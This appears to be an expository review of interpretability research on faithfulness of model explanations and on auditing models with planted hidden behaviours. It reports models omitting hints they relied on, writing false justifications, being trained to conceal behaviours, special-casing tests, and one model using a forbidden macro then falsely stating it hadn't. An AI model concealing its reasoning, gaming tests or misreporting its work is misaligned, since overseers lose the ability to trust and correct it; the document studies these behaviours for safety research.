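Researchers can use each kind of explanation to check the other. If a model writes that it carried a digit, they can look for that digit in its activations. If a model mentions a reason that is missing from a proposed circuit, and changing that reason in the prompt changes the answer, the circuit is incomplete.

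### How researchers draw an attribution graph

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's own accounts with its internals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. It uses attribution graphs, diagrams of how features affect each other and the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

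The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces all of the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features.

The transcoder copies the MLPs imperfectly. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which supply exactly what the copy is missing. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each word reads from each earlier word, at their values in the original run. The input to every feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

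$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later feature $t$. If a feature for "ends in 6" has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 0.4, it contributes 0.8.

A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the nodes and connections that most affect the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by about 90% and the amount of behaviour the graph explains by 20%. They then group features with related meanings by hand.

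The result describes the replacement network, so it is only a hypothesis about the model. To test it, the researchers change the same features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 contains parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Its features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another works out the last digit. Its features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table and leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The two results combine to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

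Ameisen and colleagues labelled these features by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting when each feature was active. This is much more reliable than reading example texts. They report making many mistakes when they labelled the features from texts alone, such as mistaking the "6 + 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect something like an addition table. Before the nonlinear step, the input that a feature receives from two numbers $a$ and $b$ has the form $g(a) + k(b)$, and any such function satisfies

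$$[g(1) + k(4)] + [g(2) + k(3)] = [g(1) + k(3)] + [g(2) + k(4)]$$

A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, so the network needs intermediate features.

When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path weakened and the path for size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" didn't fit this pattern exactly, because the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2.

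The "6 + 9" feature also worked outside arithmetic problems. In a list of academic references, the model had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume, which meant adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. It predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", it predicted 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku to give 36 + 59 in one word. After it answered 95, they asked how it got there. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1" and added the tens. This is partly right, because the model does combine the 6 and the 9. But the graph for this longer prompt showed the same parallel paths as before, and no carrying. A model learns to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training data and learns to add by a separate process, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, so nothing in training forces the two to match.

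The answer of 98 doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. Suppressing the last-digit path hardly changed the model's estimate of the sum's size, which is better evidence against carrying. A more decisive test would replace "6 + 9" with a pair that needs no carrying, such as "2 + 1". If the model carries, it should answer 83, because 3 and 5 make 8 in the tens place. If it uses parallel paths, it should answer 93, the number ending in 3 that is closest to its estimate of 92.

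### How far to trust the graph

The replacement network gives exactly the same output as the model on the prompt it was built for, because the error nodes guarantee a match. The match is therefore not evidence that the two take the same steps. Without error nodes, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as that model on only 50% of test prompts, after researchers had excluded the easiest ones.

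Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the model and its replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A single connection in a graph is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of connections.

Fixing the attention patterns hides part of the computation too. When Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed little more than a feature marking (B) as the correct option, and not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. In such a case, a reader might well learn more from asking the model than from the graph.

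Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a small hand-built network. The first layer checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and the second checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output in a single step, using one feature for each of the four inputs that make the answer true, and none of its second-layer features was ever active.

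Training encourages this by penalising each active feature according to the combined length of all the vectors it writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$. Two separate features that each write one of these vectors would be penalised for a total length of about 2.

Carrying a digit is an extra step of this kind, so its absence from the graph is weaker evidence than the presence of the two paths. The account of addition doesn't depend on the transcoder alone. Ameisen and colleagues cite earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who studied ordinary neurons and also found that language models add by combining many rules of thumb. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, reports that several groups have rebuilt the method for other models and reproduced many of the original findings.

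Addition is also an unusually favourable case because researchers can test every possible input. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes.

### Reasoning that works backwards

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to check three chains of thought. In the first, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it was computing the square root of 64, and the graph showed that it did.

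The other two problems required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. In one, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, but the researchers accept that one could have taken place without appearing there.

In the other problem, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 and division moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's written reasoning led to the new answer every time. In the square root problem, the model always reached the correct answer, whatever the user suggested.

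This last check didn't require access to activations, so researchers can repeat it on thousands of questions and on models whose internals they can't see.

### Hints that models don't mention

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested whether two models that write long chains of thought, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, disclose what influences their answers. As Anthropic describes the experiment, they asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were right and others deliberately wrong. One hint said that a Stanford professor had indicated the answer, and another put the answer in what looked like the question's metadata. If a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it.

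Claude mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and R1 did so 39% of the time. For a more worrying group of hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that didn't mention the hint were longer on average than those that did, so the models weren't leaving it out to be brief.

Chen and colleagues thought that models that relied more on their written reasoning might mention hints more often. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only correct answers. The rate at which the model mentioned hints at first rose, in relative terms, by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% and 20%, despite much more training.

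They also trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead.

These questions were easy enough that the models didn't need to write out their reasoning. On harder tasks, a model might be unable to use a hint without writing about it. Some of the unmentioned hints may also have had no effect. If the hint was right and the model's first answer was wrong, the model might have found the right answer on a second attempt without the hint.

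The figures are a baseline for early 2025, and R1's is uncertain. In repeat tests, R1 followed wrong hints much less often and seemed to mention hints more often, though the measured rate of mentions depends on which model judges the transcripts.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests become less useful as models improve, because better models are harder to mislead. They quote Anthropic's statement, in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". But newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still follow hints. They follow wrong hints less often than right ones, and when they follow a hint, they are more likely to mention it if it is wrong. GPT-5.6 models follow wrong hints relatively often and rarely mention them. However, users see only a summary of these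 newer models' reasoning, which may have left out a hint that the full text mentioned.

### Explanations that help predict answers

A hint test can show that an explanation leaves something out, but it doesn't measure what the explanation gets right. Mayne and colleagues measured whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. In a typical question, a model reads a patient's profile, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Five other models then predict its answer for a second patient, whose profile differs in at most two respects. They do this once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers built 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets, which also covered topics such as income, employees leaving their jobs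 and moral dilemmas. They scored explanations by the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that they provide, the same kind of gain that Denamganaï used for NLA descriptions. If the observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 11% to 37%. A perfect score wasn't possible because models don't always answer the same question the same way. Qwen3-32B scored 36%, but even an observer who always knew its most likely answer would have scored only 78%.

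Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even one that doesn't describe what the model did. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's.

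Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent, but another model's explanation provided roughly 90% of the benefit, so most of the gain doesn't require self-knowledge. The rest may not come from a model observing its own computation either. A model that tends to treat chest pain as important will probably mention it in its explanation and also rely on it for the next patient, even if the model has no record of how it reached its first answer.

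Some explanations made the predictions worse. For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

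Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were most often misleading about education and occupation, and no worse than usual about race, sex or age, so concealed bias doesn't seem to be the usual cause of misleading explanations.

### Comparing written reasoning with circuits

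Neither of these experiments looked inside the models. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, published a method in May that does. It produces a score for each chain of thought written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

1. In each sentence, select a few important tokens. These are ones where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.
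2. Trace a small attribution graph for those tokens, and use a second neural network to compress it into a list of numbers.
3. Average the model's activations over the sentence to get another list, which stands for the written reasoning.
4. Link the sentences into two networks, one built from the circuits and one from the written reasoning, and measure how far apart they are.

The distance combines two kinds of mismatch, under whichever pairing of sentences makes the total smallest:

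$$\text{score} = \min_{\text{pairings}} \big[\alpha \cdot \text{mismatch in links} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{mismatch in sentences}\big]$$

A high score suggests that the written reasoning doesn't match the computation. The method traces only selected tokens, 62% to 69% fewer than an earlier circuit method, which makes it practical for long texts.

On four sets of logical, factual, mathematical and biological questions, the method agreed with human labels 69% to 78% of the time, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that read only the text. Removing the network that encodes the circuits lowered the method's average agreement from 75.5% to 65.5%, so the circuits seem to contribute something.

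The human labels are the weak point. Annotators marked reasoning as unfaithful if, for instance, it seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance or its steps didn't connect to the question. But they judged this from observable signs, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by how it looks. An annotator would probably label Haiku's account of carrying the one as faithful. Shen and colleagues trained their method to give a low score to anything labelled faithful, so with enough examples like this it would learn to give low scores to the mismatch it was built to detect.

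The score is also hard to interpret. Both networks come from the model's activations, and training can adjust how they are compared until the distance fits the labels, so a reader can't tell from a high score which written step is false. The method transferred poorly between mathematical questions and other subjects, which suggests it partly learned what unfaithful reasoning looks like in each subject.

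### Why the studies disagree

These studies measure different properties under the name "faithfulness". Chen and colleagues measured omission, Mayne and colleagues measured prediction, and Lindsey and colleagues checked whether the written steps matched the model's mechanism. Shen and colleagues also targeted the mechanism, but trained and scored their method against human judgements.

An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another. Haiku's account of carrying the one gives the right answer to any sum, so it predicts the model's answers wherever the model adds correctly. It is behaviourally faithful on those sums, but it lacks explanatory faithfulness because the model didn't use those steps. A model that follows a professor's hint about a medical question and then writes a sound medical argument has omitted what changed its answer, but the argument may still help a reader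 predict its answers to similar questions without hints.

The numbers aren't comparable either, and a model could easily have both scores. Claude's 25% is a share of explanations in cases where a hint changed the answer. The 11% to 37% in Mayne and colleagues' study is a reduction in observers' errors on questions without planted hints.

Which property matters depends on the use. A hospital that wants to predict how a model will assess its next patient can benefit from explanations that improve predictions on average. A developer who reads chains of thought to catch cheating needs them to mention the cheating every time. Mayne and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to models with a reason to hide their reasoning. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, trained a small Gemma model of this kind. It answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, but never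 mentioned a hint.

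## Audits of models with known hidden behaviour

Singhal and Kumar trained their Gemma model to rely on hints it never mentioned, so they knew that it did. Other researchers use the same approach to test interpretability methods. They train a model to follow a hidden rule or tendency and call it a model organism, after the species that biologists study in place of harder ones. They then give the model to an investigator, usually another language model, and measure whether internal explanations help the investigator find the behaviour or predict the model's answers. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its activations, weights or gradients.

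### Predicting a hidden rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to answer yes or no based on ten facts about a case. Depending on the scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car, whether to recommend a film or whether a request violates a safety policy. Each model's hidden rule is a randomly chosen decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next. For instance, a model might report a violation only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The trees used one to four of the ten facts, and every model followed its tree on more than 95% of new cases.

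A third of the models also learned to explain their answers by naming the facts in their rule. Another third learned to give false explanations, taken from a second tree that used none of the same facts. The rest were not trained to explain their answers. Zhong and colleagues call the true explanations faithful because they match the rule that governs the answers. This is behavioural faithfulness, since nobody checked whether the network works through the tree step by step.

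The investigator, GPT-5.1, saw a model's answers to ten cases and the output of one method, and wrote down a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other cases. The table shows how often it predicted the model's answer:

| What the investigator had besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
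| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The logit lens treats a middle-layer activation as if it were the final one, to see which words it favours. The gradient method measures how much a small change to each input word would move the answer:

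$$s_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial\,(\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}})}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert$$

Here $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$ are the model's scores for the two answers and $e_t$ is the embedding of word $t$. If the score for "BMW" is large, the rule probably involves the brand. Relevance patching uses a modified version of this calculation.

When the model's explanation was missing or false, these two methods improved predictions by 2.6 to 4.7 percentage points. The other white-box methods gained at most half a point. Relevance patching helped more when the investigator had fewer examples, with a lead of about 10 points when the investigator saw only three answers.

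The improvements are small compared with what better use of the ten answers can achieve. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for decision trees consistent with those answers and combines their votes. With no access to the model's internals, it scored 77.1% for models without explanations and 78.5% for models with false ones, where it almost matched relevance patching. The program has an unfair advantage because it searches only for trees, and the hidden rule is a tree. But its success shows that GPT-5.1 had not used all the information in the answers, so part of a white-box method's benefit could come from helping the investigator reason about evidence it already had.

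### How a truthful model can flatter a white-box method

For models with true explanations, relevance patching raised accuracy from 73.0% to 79.4%. Asking the model to complete the sentence "yes, because" worked at least as well, with an accuracy of 81.8%, so the gain from patching does not show that the investigator needed access to the model's internals.

Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. A white-box tool may produce the right answer only because the model would have revealed it anyway, and an evaluation that doesn't include asking the model will give the tool credit for the discovery. They prove a limit on how much a tool can really add. Let $Y$ be the model's answer to a new case $X$, $D$ the answers already seen, $V$ the model's explanation and $W$ the tool's output. For the best possible predictor,

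$$\text{gain in accuracy from } W \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

$I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much $W$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already has everything else. If $I$ is zero, the tool can't help a perfect predictor, but it can still improve real investigators' scores by repeating or reorganising information they already have.

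Asking the model for an explanation has the opposite effect when the explanation is false. Investigators who read false explanations did slightly worse than those given no extra information and named facts from the false rule more often than expected by chance.

### What the gradients measured

Relevance patching identified which facts mattered much better than its accuracy suggests. Zhong and colleagues compared the facts in each proposed rule with those in the true one, using the F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrongly included facts. For models without explanations, relevance patching scored 78.4%, compared with 61.6% for the ten answers alone. But an investigator could identify the right facts in a four-fact tree and still predict badly, because the tree has 15 branching points, each with its own threshold.

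For the car models, whether a fact was in the rule explained 56% of the variance in the scores from relevance patching, 19% for ordinary gradients, and no more than about 2% for the SAE methods and the logit lens. The logit lens scores depended most on which fact was being scored, so a fact such as the brand could get a high score whether or not the model used it. The experiments on probes showed the same gap between the information present in a network and the information it uses.

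The SAEs and transcoders came from a collection made for the original Gemma, so they may have lacked features for the new rules. Their poor results are therefore weaker evidence against SAEs in general. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend about a day trying 78 ways to improve the investigator. The agent found no new source of useful information, and its best version was only 1 or 2 points more accurate than relevance patching.

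An ordinary gradient measures how small changes to the input embeddings affect the final scores. Anyone who can make those changes and measure the scores can estimate it without reading any hidden activations. Its success is good evidence that causal measurements are more useful than lists of active concepts for this task. But because the gradient doesn't describe the network's internal steps, its success doesn't show that anyone has understood the computation between input and output.

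### Finding a behaviour without knowing what to look for

In Pando, the investigator knows that there is a rule about ten named facts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) sets a more open problem. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. Many of them then revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. Some were trained only to imitate answers with these admissions removed, while others had stricter training that also penalised such admissions.

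The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the audited model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which did not use the model's internals. With that tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued each one as plain text rather than in a chat. This worked especially well on models trained on documents, perhaps because they had learned about the behaviour in that format.

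White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points for models with the stricter training. Steering models towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

Some individual results were more impressive than these averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Using chat alone, the investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 when given SAE features, some of which concerned AI governance and criticism of governments. But an activation oracle raised this to 14, and two black-box tools raised it to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the white-box tools helped to find this. The investigator usually found it by making the model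 write the user's side of a conversation, because the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

### From evidence to a conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool on its own, partly by asking a language model that knew the hidden behaviour whether the tool's output pointed to that behaviour. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the investigator. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

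In two thirds of the runs where the investigator could ask a model to continue plain text, it never did so. Other tools misled it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time following up these false confessions.

The investigator could also fail to recognise the right evidence. One model wrote code that produced the expected answers for particular tests without solving the problem. The SAE returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is closely related to this behaviour. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for the cheating. The clue is easy to recognise for someone who already knows the answer, but an investigator has to think of the right hypothesis among thousands.

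This is a serious problem for demonstrations in which researchers pick out a feature matching a behaviour they already know about. However, Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study appeared, and Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. The scoring is also generous in that a real auditor with ten guesses would still have to determine which was right.

### Looking for the cause of a planted misalignment

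The best result for a white-box tool in an audit comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who tested their natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier researchers had trained this model on invented documents about a University of Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The fictional study claimed that all reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide why.

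The auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the cause of these odd habits. A run counted as a success only if the agent's report established that the model knew its biases were a documented flaw in reward models. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the response, and found references to known reward model biases. SAEs revealed individual habits, such as the one about chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

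This is a large relative improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward model bias, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model might not know to choose that layer. NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar effect in Qwen3-8B, where an NLA revealed some secret words more reliably from earlier layers than from the layer it was trained on. The researchers also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. The change is reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it probably helped the NLA most.

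The NLA's benefit also depended on which training data the agent could search. When the agent could search only the first stage, which contained the invented documents, it often found them almost at once, and the NLA made no difference. When the agent could search all the data, it looked mostly in the later stages, and the NLA helped.

### Planted behaviour and ordinary training

Researchers can plant a behaviour in a model to test whether a method can find it, but a planted behaviour may be much easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Training a model on one narrow subject can leave traces in its activations even when the conversation is about something else. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested twelve models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) made for ordinary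 models stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects whether an audit finds a hidden behaviour. They gave models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models that had learned it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another quirky model's answers. Mixing the quirk into a model's normal training data, which is closer to how an unwanted tendency might develop, also tended to make it harder to find. The models had only about a billion parameters, but the comparison is strong evidence that an audit's success depends on how researchers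 planted the behaviour, as well as on the tool.

Black-box audits have a similar weakness. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that investigators without white-box tools did better on models that mentioned their planted bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. The effect of white-box tools depended on the bias. All three tools tested helped investigators find racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find.

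Barez and colleagues conclude that current mechanistic tools give automated investigators no clear advantage, citing Karvonen and colleagues' negative result on behaviour that nobody had planted. Planting may not fully explain the contrast with the NLA audit, because the tasks also differed. The investigator in the NLA audit had to discover an unknown motive, while the one in Karvonen and colleagues' study had to judge whether a proposed cause was real. Pando used planted rules and also found that most white-box methods failed to improve predictions. Activations may therefore be more useful for detecting an unexpected concept than for identifying what causes an answer, whether or not anyone planted the behaviour.

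Researchers can also build tests from faults a model already has, which avoids the traces left by planting a behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result without disclosing it. Some NLA descriptions of these passages included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the results as invented. The scores varied too much between training runs to compare different NLAs.

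### Useful explanations and faithful ones

These audits measure whether an explanation is useful for reaching a correct conclusion or prediction, and an unfaithful explanation can be useful too. In the audit of the model with reward model biases, the NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned about the fictional Oxford study. When the study appeared in an explanation, the information could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. Either source would reveal what the model had learned, but only information from the activation would show that the model was representing the study when it added chocolate to a recipe.

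Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own answers, and trained a Llama model on the same data about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. A model can therefore learn to usefully predict its own behaviour without drawing on any information about its internals that an outsider lacks.

An explanation can also be faithful without being useful, and the label for the programming-problems feature may have been an example. The investigator needed to find out that the model was cheating on tests, and it couldn't infer that from an accurate label for one active feature alone.

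A lead often doesn't need to be reliable if the auditor can check it another way. A description that suggests a bias towards Anthropic's researchers is useful even if such descriptions are usually wrong, because the auditor can test for the bias with a few prompts. Motives are harder to check. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The code shows that this statement is false. The NLA's descriptions also suggested that the model meant to mislead a grader, which the code alone can't establish. Šekrst and Geld argue that accepting such descriptions without verifying them brings back the problem NLAs were supposed to solve, because the auditor is again trusting fluent text about a hidden process.

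An auditor who wants to clear a model can't treat an explanation merely as a lead, because finding nothing is reassuring only if the method would probably have found a problem. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden motive, that an audit detects it 15% of the time, and that it never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability that the model has a hidden motive is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.85}{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90} \approx 8.6\%$$

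The audit has reduced the estimated risk from 10% to 8.6%. Even this reduction assumes that a motive from ordinary training would be as easy to detect as the planted one.
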